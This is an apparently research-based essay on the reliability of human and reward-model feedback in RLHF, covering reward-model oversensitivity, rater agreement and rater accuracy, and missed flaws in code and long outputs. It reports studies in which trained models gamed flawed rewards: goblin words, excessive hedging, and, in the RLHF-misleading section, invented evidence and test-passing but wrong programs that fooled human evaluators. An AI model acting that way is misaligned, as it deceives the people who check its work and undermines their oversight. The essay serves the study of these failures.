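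OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a harmless preference can spread. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. One goblin in one answer does little harm, but the habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI eventually removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because the preference came from an automated reward rather than from raters, the case shows how a small one-sided preference can affect training but isn't evidence that raters have one.

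A reward model can also give different scores to equally good answers. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. They argue that a reward model should have both discriminative ability, the probability that it scores a better answer above a worse one, and specificity, the probability that it gives two equally good answers the same score, within a small tolerance. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

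One of their prompts asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers, since Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah the men's doubles. A popular reward model, Skywork V1, gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four leading reward models on prompts with several correct answers. The models scored right answers above wrong ones 93% to 99% of the time. Their specificity was only 35% to 45%, even though the researchers counted two scores as equal if they differed by less than a tenth of the spread for that prompt.

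A reward model can rank better answers above worse ones (high discriminative ability) and still give different scores to equally good answers (low specificity). Suppose quality comes in whole steps and the model adds a random error of less than half a step in either direction to each score. It will always rank a better answer above a worse one. But if the errors are spread evenly over that range, the scores of two equally good answers will differ by more than a tenth of a step 81% of the time. An accuracy test that uses only pairs with a clear winner can't detect these differences.

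The prompts come from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that includes a test for the problem. To pass, a reward model must leave a larger score gap between right and wrong answers than between its highest- and lowest-scored right answers. Otherwise, training may favour one right answer over another more strongly than it favours right answers over wrong ones. In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments, the four reward models passed on only 21% to 52% of the prompts.

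The differences matter because common training methods reward an output for scoring above a baseline, such as the average score of a batch of outputs for the same prompt. Even if every output in the batch is correct, the language model can still raise its score by adopting whatever features the reward model happens to score higher.

Viswanathan and colleagues built a set of comparisons in which 80% of the pairs had one answer that followed the instructions and one that didn't. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained a reward model on these choices and then a language model on its scores. The language model at first got better at following instructions, then filled its answers with hedges and got worse. Asked a riddle, it eventually answered "a Casino possibly". When pairs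 of this second kind made up 10% of the set, performance still declined, but less.

If correctness is the standard, the pairs about hedging have a true gap and an expected loss of zero. They still damaged the model, which is the clearest evidence against adding up losses one pair at a time. But the researchers made hedging win every time, so the experiment is better evidence about consistent preferences than about random errors on near-ties. We also can't tell from the specificity figures how much of the oversensitivity comes from raters and how much from reward model training.

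To fix this, the researchers score each answer several times with small random parts of the reward model switched off, group the answers whose scores are too close to tell apart, and give each group a single reward. This reduced the hedging. It improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons with ordinary reward models and made no significant difference in the other 14, though all the comparisons used the same small language model. Grouping can also hide real differences. For one reward model, it raised specificity from 41% to 79% but cut discriminative ability from 97% to 83%.

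### Better models, more near-ties

Near-ties probably become more common as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected, using better versions of the model as they became available. The share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. A reward model trained on the data matched the raters' choices on 79% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.5% of the "negligibly better" or "unsure" ones, close to the 50% expected by chance.

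These labels record the perceived gap, so the growing number of pairs labeled as close may include hidden flaws as well as true near-ties. In the invented example, suppose a better model turns all 70 visible large-gap pairs into near-ties but keeps its 30 hidden flaws. Near-ties then account for 96% of the errors, but the hidden flaws' share of the loss rises from 47% to just over half.

Some developers discard near-ties. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained on pairs in which raters had marked one response "significantly better" or "better" than the other and dropped pairs with similar responses. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, supports part of this policy. It used a language model to score the answers and found that pairs two or three points apart gave the best training results. Pairs one point apart added noise, and pairs four or more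 points apart encouraged overfitting.

Dropping close calls should reduce the harm from true near-ties with little downside. But the two green bean recipes would often look like a close call too, and the developer would then drop that pair.

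## Do raters err less when the gap between two answers is larger?

A developer who drops close calls assumes that raters are more reliable on the pairs they consider clear. Raters do agree more often on clear pairs, both with each other and with their own earlier choices. However, most of the studies that found this had no gold labels, and several let the raters decide which pairs were close. The studies are therefore good evidence that raters are more consistent on clear pairs, but poor evidence that they are more accurate.

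### Early evidence from summaries and chatbots

When OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in 2020, its researchers compared pairs of summaries themselves. Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where the same trained model had written both summaries, and about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, where a model had written one summary and a person the other.

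The source of the summaries determined which pairs counted as hard, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how close a pair was. Two summaries from the same model are usually closer in quality than one from a model and one from a person, although either may leave out the main point of the post.

Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons. Some of the original disagreement probably arose because one person had missed something that another could point out, but discussion can also lead people to agree on the wrong answer. The researchers also disagreed with each other too often for their own choices to serve as gold labels. On one set of summaries, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time, while contractors agreed with them 77% of the time.

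Meta's reward models for Llama 2 also matched raters' choices more often on pairs where raters had marked a stronger preference. On safety comparisons, the safety reward model's accuracy fell from 94% on the clearest pairs to 55% on the closest. But this accuracy is measured against the raters' own labels, so if raters reliably prefer a certain kind of bad answer, a reward model that has learned the same preference still scores well.

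### A perfect score built into the data

Khorasani and colleagues ran a more direct test on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of comparisons from Nvidia. Raters had marked their preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better, which count as 1, 2 and 3 points. The researchers hid each rater's vote in turn and, if the remaining raters all preferred the same answer, checked whether the hidden vote matched. When the remaining raters' preference averaged between 1 and 1.5 points, the hidden vote matched in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. When the average was higher, it matched in all 3,929 cases.

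The raters agreed in all 3,929 cases because of how Nvidia prepared the data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that they collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Ratings are negative when the rater prefers the first answer and positive when the rater prefers the second. If two of the three raters give +2 and the third finds the first answer slightly better (−1), their ratings differ by three points, so the pair is dropped. The three raters on a remaining pair can disagree about which answer is better only if they all said "slightly better".

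The filter therefore guarantees 100% agreement at the higher strengths, whatever the raters originally thought. It almost certainly also inflates the 96.35%, because it removes every strong dissent. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the perfect scores don't imply universal agreement, since the scores exclude cases in which the remaining raters were split.

Wang and colleagues drop disputed pairs partly because raters may have "missed important aspects" of the answers. But such a filter can also remove the votes of a correct minority, so that support for the wrong answer looks unanimous. Suppose five raters compare the two green bean recipes. Two know about botulism and find the pressure-canner recipe much better, while the other three slightly prefer the boiling-water recipe. The three mild votes agree most with each other, so the filter keeps only those, and the dataset shows three votes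 out of three for the dangerous recipe.

Filtering can change reported agreement a great deal. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper on an earlier dataset in the series, measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers kept only the three closest ratings and added other quality checks. They excluded about half of all ratings.

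### Changing one's mind after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer drawing on personal information about the participant and the other not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer on 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had called it "much better", and on 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

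The difference is in the expected direction, but one at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six even if strength had no effect. The answers also come from only ten people.

People who had judged one answer much better failed to choose it again about a quarter of the time, which is perhaps more surprising. Some may only have moved to "about the same", which would also count as a change. Because both sittings are noisy, a single choice is also more reliable than the repeat rate. Someone who picks their usual favourite 85% of the time will make the same choice twice 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

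The participants were reporting which answer they would rather receive, so there was no outside standard by which their choices could be wrong. Their changes of mind are evidence about the noise scale, not about errors.

### Other measures of closeness

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank long research reports by six AI systems. Two experts judged each set of three reports, and reading a set took 45 to 50 minutes. They agreed on 73.1% of the pairs from the systems ranked first and last, but on only 55.3% of the pairs from the systems ranked first and second. If only one expert called a pair a tie, this counted as disagreement, so the figures are lower than a forced choice would have produced.

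The experts didn't say how strongly they preferred each report, so the researchers didn't sort the pairs by how certain the experts felt. But they did use the experts' rankings to decide which systems were far apart. Two systems end up at opposite ends of a ranking partly because the experts agree about them, so some of the rise in agreement comes from measuring the gap this way.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* measured hesitation instead. Raters had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, so their mouse movements recorded the path each of them took through the prompt and the two answers. Raters who disagreed went back and forth more and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315 for raters who agreed. Both findings are consistent with the raters who disagreed facing a harder choice.

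Other results from the same experiment fit less well. Raters who agreed re-read passages more often, and most often they returned to the answer they went on to choose, perhaps to confirm their decision. Raters also re-read no more often when the two answers were similar in meaning, as they might have if near-ties prompted re-reading. But similarity in meaning is a poor measure of closeness in quality, since the two bean recipes would count as very similar in meaning.

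### Disagreements that noise doesn't explain

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied individual votes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including votes that the HelpSteer2 filter had removed. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, raters scored each answer separately, and the researchers took the difference between the scores as the strength of preference.

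In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one rater found the first answer significantly better and another found the second significantly better. If raters were all making noisy estimates of the same small gap, most of their disagreements should be mild.

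Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Advice on gold or silver necklaces in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two regional hot pots compared in a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
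| Taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest physical ways to discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | Two ways to handle a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A question about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

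They attribute more than 75% of the disagreements at least partly to factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests, and conclude that most reflect personal preference, not error. But they left out pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none, and most disagreements about near-ties should be in that group. The 75% therefore applies only to disagreements in which at least one rater had more than a slight preference, and we can't use it to estimate what share of all disagreement comes from close pairs.

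Their findings show that a pair can look like a near-tie even when no rater finds it close. If half the raters much prefer the long necklace answer and half much prefer the short one, the average preference is zero. A developer who saw only the average would think the raters were undecided.

The last row of the table covers flaws that some raters noticed and others missed or forgave. A flaw that every rater missed would cause no disagreement, so it couldn't appear there.

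Raters also make some errors on easy pairs. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the human labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset with the scores of eight leading reward models. All eight scored the rejected answer higher on 7% of the pairs, and in many of these the better answer was obvious. In one, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred an answer that suggests asking the dog to one that suggests a large bed, a pillow and some toys.

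Yeh and colleagues asked three new raters to judge 40 pairs from this group and explain their choices. The researchers attributed 64% of the cases where most of the new raters also rejected the original label to plain mislabelling. If that sample is typical, mislabelled pairs in this group make up less than 5% of the dataset, which is close to the minimum error rate of 5% implied by Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters sometimes answer at random. However, 40 pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

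The researchers name five other sources of unreliable labels. Some questions are subjective, and raters may apply different criteria or set different thresholds for the same criterion. In some pairs, both answers make harmful suggestions or both contain misinformation or irrelevant material, so the rater must choose between two bad answers.

The mix of causes was very different among pairs on which the new raters disagreed with each other. Mislabelling accounted for only 2% of these cases, compared with 37% for different thresholds, 29% for different criteria and 28% for subjective questions. Different thresholds most resemble near-ties, because raters see the same subtle difference but disagree about how much it matters. The new raters had to explain their choices, which probably kept them from making careless mistakes. Even so, the contrast suggests that searching for disagreement will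 reveal different errors than checking labels against an outside standard.

### Who decides that the gap is large?

Studies that sort pairs by how strongly raters prefer one answer are sorting them by the perceived gap. Their results support the psychophysical prediction that raters choose more consistently as that gap grows, but don't establish that raters make fewer errors when the true gap is larger.

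The labels also vary with who supplies them. In HelpSteer3, one company managed the raters for most of the data, and their overall verdicts clustered around "better". Another company managed the raters for the multilingual data, and their verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences between answers. If the training differed, raters at one company could label a pair "better" while raters at the other labelled the same pair "slightly better".

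Nvidia's raters also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, but a justification is weak evidence that a preference is firm. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and explained why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People failed to report the switch 91% of the time. One participant chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the switch praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

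The page didn't show the other answer for comparison, and some participants seem to have noticed the switch without objecting. Weak preferences were easier to switch than strong ones in AI judges, but Wu didn't test this in people. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think people's strong preferences are as easy to switch as their weak ones.

Studies of confidence give a stronger reason to doubt strength labels. In the research described in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, people answered questions with two options and rated their confidence. The researchers deliberately included questions that most people get wrong. People who chose the majority answer were more confident than those who chose the other, even when the majority was wrong. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports that this pattern has appeared in about 20 tasks.

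The proposed explanation is that people think of several cues, choose the answer that most of them support, and feel more confident the larger that majority is. For example, suppose raters are asked whether Rome or New York is further north. If 70% of the available cues, such as snow in Central Park, point to New York, and each rater thinks of seven at random, 87% of raters will choose New York. On average, 74% of their cues will support their answer, compared with 61% for the 13% of raters who choose Rome. Rome is in fact further north, so the raters who are wrong will feel surer than those who are right.

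Confidence and strength of preference are not quite the same, since a rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better. But on factual questions, a rater who feels sure that one answer is wrong will probably call the other much better.

### Why agreement can't reveal shared errors

In the example about Rome, two raters choose the same city 78% of the time (0.874² + 0.126²). If 70% of the cues pointed to Rome instead, two raters would agree just as often and be just as confident, but 87% of raters would be right rather than 13%.

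There is a general limit on what agreement can tell us. When two raters disagree about a pair with a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. If they disagree on a share d of the pairs, their average accuracy can lie anywhere between d/2 and 1 − d/2. For levels of agreement like those among OpenAI's researchers, this gives:

| Agreement | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
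|---|---|---|
| 65% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 90% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

The lowest accuracy figures are implausible for summaries of Reddit posts. But the range of possible accuracy widens as agreement rises, because two raters who agree may both be right or both be wrong, whereas if they disagree, one must be wrong. The curves are therefore least informative about accuracy on the clear pairs, where raters agree most.

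Agreement studies are biased towards the view that feedback fails mostly on near-ties, because they record random errors on near-ties as disagreement but can't detect a hidden flaw that most raters miss. Those raters agree with each other, and may also label their preference as strong.

Raters can make the same error without sharing a false belief, for example by skipping the same text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that raters tended to skip words near the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected, and that those who agreed had read no more of the text than those who disagreed. If the last line of a recipe contains a dangerous instruction, two raters who both stop reading early will miss it and probably agree about the recipe. Researchers need gold labels to find out how often this happens.

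## Are long and technical outputs judged less accurately?

Studies with gold labels suggest that people judge long and technical outputs less accurately. People who had a few minutes per item misjudged 31% to 43% of a model's programs and answers about long passages, and experienced programmers missed bugs after spending most of an hour with the code. However, none of these studies varied length alone, and raters also did very badly on some short items that required specialist knowledge.

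### Three minutes for 5,000 tokens

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge outputs from the same models before and after RLHF. They wanted to know whether the training made the outputs better or only more convincing.

In the first task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write and run their own tests.

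The gold labels came from slower, more thorough checks. Three to five people had answered each question about a passage with no time limit, and each programming problem had 34 tests on average. Wen and colleagues dropped the weakest candidates after a trial round and paid more for correct judgements, so their evaluators were probably more careful than ordinary raters.

Two reward models were tried on the questions. One was trained on people's verdicts on this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models.

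| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in share of outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

The error rates before RLHF are the better evidence about length. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so an evaluator could read only a fifth of it in the time allowed. If a single sentence settles the question, someone who reads a random fifth of the passage will find it 20% of the time and guess otherwise, for an error rate of 40%. The measured rates are close to this, but that may be a coincidence, since evaluators could skim and the model's argument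 might have led them to the right part of the passage or the wrong one.

These errors behave like lapses, because a sentence the rater never reached can't affect the judgement, however serious the mistake it would have revealed. More time should help, since the people who supplied the gold labels had as much as they wanted, but Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits.

### Why evaluators did worse after the training

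The evaluators had the same tasks and time limits for both versions of each model, so length can't explain why they made more errors after RLHF. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors either. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the training, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

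The figures for approval and error don't fit the explanation that evaluators became more willing to accept all outputs, right or wrong. The models' real accuracy barely changed, and extra approval raises the error rate only when it goes to wrong outputs. On the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs. On the questions with the task-specific reward, the figures imply that evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and about five fewer right ones.

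In signal detection terms, the evaluators' sensitivity fell. If their threshold for objecting stayed the same, the rise in false positives on programs means they were about half a standard deviation less suspicious of the average wrong program than before.

The 58.5% error rate is also evidence of bias. About half of the model's answers were right, so guessing would produce an error rate of about 50%.

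Wen and colleagues read the outputs to see what had changed. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more plausible, such as statistics. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model's code was harder to read and avoided the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One of its programs passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

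After the training, more evaluators accepted wrong answers to the questions with complete confidence. On the programs, they mostly chose 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as real probabilities, because the pay scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure".

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training made misleading behaviour much more likely. The training code cut the passages off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against them.

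Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model that could read the full passages and reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original model's had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They also found that about 30% of the programming problems were too long for the training limit, and that the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two models.

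Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say popular training software often truncates text and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate hurried people who can't check a long source.

The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF trains models to mislead people. It weakens the evidence about raters less, since they had the full passages and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. In the original paper, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for real correctness, and the wrong outputs then misled evaluators far less often. A flawed reward therefore seems to be the cause, whether the flaw comes from human judgement or from a bug.

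Another limit is that the models had only 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Programs also earned their reward by passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, rather than from human labels, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63), but a reward model trained on real comparisons might have different weaknesses.

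### Fifty minutes for a short program

Giving raters more time doesn't solve the problem by itself. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues studied contractors from the group that rated outputs for ChatGPT's training (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to review each piece of code, which was usually short. They could run the code, look things up and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

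McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so that the bugs' locations would be known. Each contractor was supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which should have put AI critics at a disadvantage. Even so, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a related model that OpenAI trained to criticise answers, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The paper shows the catch rates as bars without numbers, so there is no exact figure for human reviewers.

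They offer three reasons for the reviewers' results, starting with the most important:

- Reviewers made fewer comments than the AI critics.
- Some didn't know the relevant software library.
- Some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

A review that ends too soon resembles a lapse. A reviewer who doesn't know a library can barely detect its misuse, and another hour with the same code may not help. A bug that is hard to spot gives a weak signal that noise can mask, so a second look might catch it.

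The planted bugs were more severe on average than the bugs that raters had caught in ordinary work, and harder to find. This shows that even a reviewer with plenty of time can see little difference between two outputs when one is much worse. It doesn't show how often serious bugs are hard to see in real outputs, because contractors were trying to hide the planted ones. Silent defects in agent-written code are more direct evidence of that.

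### Errors in "flawless" training data

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the answers weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. The researchers counted hundreds of such errors. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

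The difference between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were already more likely to be bad. There were no gold labels here either, so some contractors could have lowered a fair rating because of a persuasive but mistaken critique. Still, a second rating made without a critique would have left many of these errors in the data.

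People can also miss flaws in easy material. In 2022, OpenAI asked people to check summaries that others had deliberately written to mislead, each with an important but subtle flaw. OpenAI didn't consider summarising difficult for humans, yet readers found the intended flaw only 27% of the time without help, and 45% of the time with AI critiques.

### What AI critics get wrong

CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. In effect, a critic that simply says more has a lower threshold for reporting problems.

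Adding a person improved this trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and their critiques contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so they acted mainly as a filter. On bugs from real training data, other contractors preferred the assisted critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unaided people 63% of the time. Adding a person therefore reduced false alarms but did not improve the overall rating.

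McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether assisted ratings lead to a better language model. They point out that critic models could replace some human biases with new ones, and that a consistent new bias might make training worse. OpenAI has since said on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's later code reviewer can run code and search the rest of a project. With these tools, GPT-5.1-Codex found a larger share of real bugs than GPT-5 and made a smaller share of spurious comments.

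### Accepting a suggestion to avoid work

Raters may also accept wrong outputs because objecting takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that supposedly came from an AI system, though the researchers had chosen it. Half the participants only had to say whether the figure was right. The others also had to correct it if they said it was wrong.

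People who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%). The extra work appears to have raised their threshold for objecting without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. A developer who cares mainly about missed flaws should still worry, because overall accuracy doesn't show the increase in accepted errors.

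The kind of error mattered far more than the extra work:

| What participants had to notice | Share who judged correctly |
|---|---|
| A spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |
| That a correct figure followed a technical accounting rule | 21% |

The last two rows are both well below 50%, so random noise can't explain them. A bias towards accepting can't explain both either, because most people accepted a wrong figure in the third row but rejected a right one in the fourth. They probably shared a mistaken idea of what the table meant. Each of these rows seems to rest on one table, so the percentages may not apply to technical material in general.

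These items took less than a minute on average, so they are good evidence that even a short output can be hard to judge. Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in the raw data, but when Beck and colleagues controlled for people's other characteristics, those who took longer did somewhat better. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more wrong figures but also rejected more right ones, and did better overall.

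### Experts agree more on narrower questions

Specialists should know the rules that the participants in that experiment didn't. But studies of expert grading rarely have gold labels, because the experts are usually the best judges available. These studies mostly measure agreement among experts, which doesn't reveal errors the experts share.

*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, had experts compare documents and other work products from their own occupations without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers on one set of Reddit summaries. The pairs and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but long professional work evidently doesn't have to produce much more disagreement than short summaries if experts have time to read it. In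 Hwang and colleagues' study of long research reports, agreement depended heavily on which systems the experts were comparing.

The precision of the question seems to matter at least as much as the length of the output. *IMProofBench* (2025) tested AI models on research-level mathematics, and several people graded the same answers to 43 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the argument contained faulty logic. They gave the same overall grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time. Some of the extra graders knew less about a problem than its main grader, so these figures may understate the main graders' reliability.

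Chance alone makes two people agree on a yes-or-no question at least half the time, so 66.7% is not impressive. But it doesn't mean that the graders felt unsure. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of AI-written proofs, could mark a proof as right, wrong or uncertain, and they marked less than 3% as uncertain. Those were different proofs and judges, but the low rate shows that people who check mathematics don't always hesitate much.

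Agreement is highest when someone has already broken the question into factual checks. In *MKA* (2026), another test of AI on professional tasks, pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts about rubric items such as the value of a calculation or the presence of a required field. McAleese and colleagues similarly found that their contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than on which critique was better. A precise question probably reduces noise because everyone knows where to look, but a rubric doesn't cover flaws that its writer didn't think of.

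*Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) asked ten experts to judge key steps in plans for making complicated molecules. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.24 for strategic value, 0.23 for feasibility and 0.13 for elegance. Experts could reasonably have different tastes in elegance, but feasibility is closer to a question of fact. A reaction either works or doesn't, so at least some of the disagreement about feasibility must be error.

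Some expert disagreement looks like ordinary noise. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four school counselling experts rated the same 24 sessions. Reliability was 0.53 for a single expert's rating and 0.82 for the average of all four, an increase that the standard formula for averaging independent errors predicts. The experts' scores matched exactly 47% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time, so most disagreements were small.

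### One output or two

In most of the studies with gold labels, people judged one output at a time, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons. The threshold for objecting matters less in a comparison, so the change Beck and colleagues found when corrections took more work might have little effect on which of two outputs a rater chose.

If raters get worse at judging single programs, they should also get worse at comparing pairs. Suppose a rater picks the sound program from a pair 76% of the time. If wrong programs looked half a standard deviation less suspicious, as they seem to have done in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the signal detection model predicts that this would drop to about 64%. The drop could be smaller in practice if seeing a sound program alongside makes the flaw easier to spot, or larger if the rater has twice as much to read in the same time.

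In one experiment with real pairs, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that had passed a set of tests and one that had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, and they couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder.

In every pair, one program worked and the other didn't, so none of the pairs were near-ties by the developer's standard, even when contractors found them hard to tell apart. If contractors were more accurate on the easier problems, either the flaws there were more visible or the contractors' impressions were less noisy, but we can't tell which from their choices.

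Critiques from an early AI critic made no significant difference in this experiment. The researchers suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic as well. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each one, but the critic got only one attempt to find the bug.

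## Do raters notice serious flaws that do not show?

People miss many serious flaws that give no visible sign, and they usually feel confident about the work they just approved. The most direct evidence comes from programming, where researchers can plant a flaw and control whether anything draws attention to it. Most misses happen because people never run the one check that would expose the flaw. Other experiments suggest people also miss flaws because they aren't looking for that kind of problem, or because such flaws are rare.

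### Six small programs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The tasks involved features of gym software, such as class timetables and members' bills. For each person, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code with a visible defect in two.

Participants had to run a set of checks and could hand in the program only once it passed. Code with a silent defect passed, while code with a visible defect failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could also read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

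They fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues give no figure for the visible defects, saying only that participants "readily identified" them. A figure would mean little, since nobody could move on until the checks passed. The visible defects were also cruder. In the billing task, the visible defect made the program return an empty result, whereas the silent one made it ignore refunds. The two kinds of defect therefore differed in seriousness as well as visibility.

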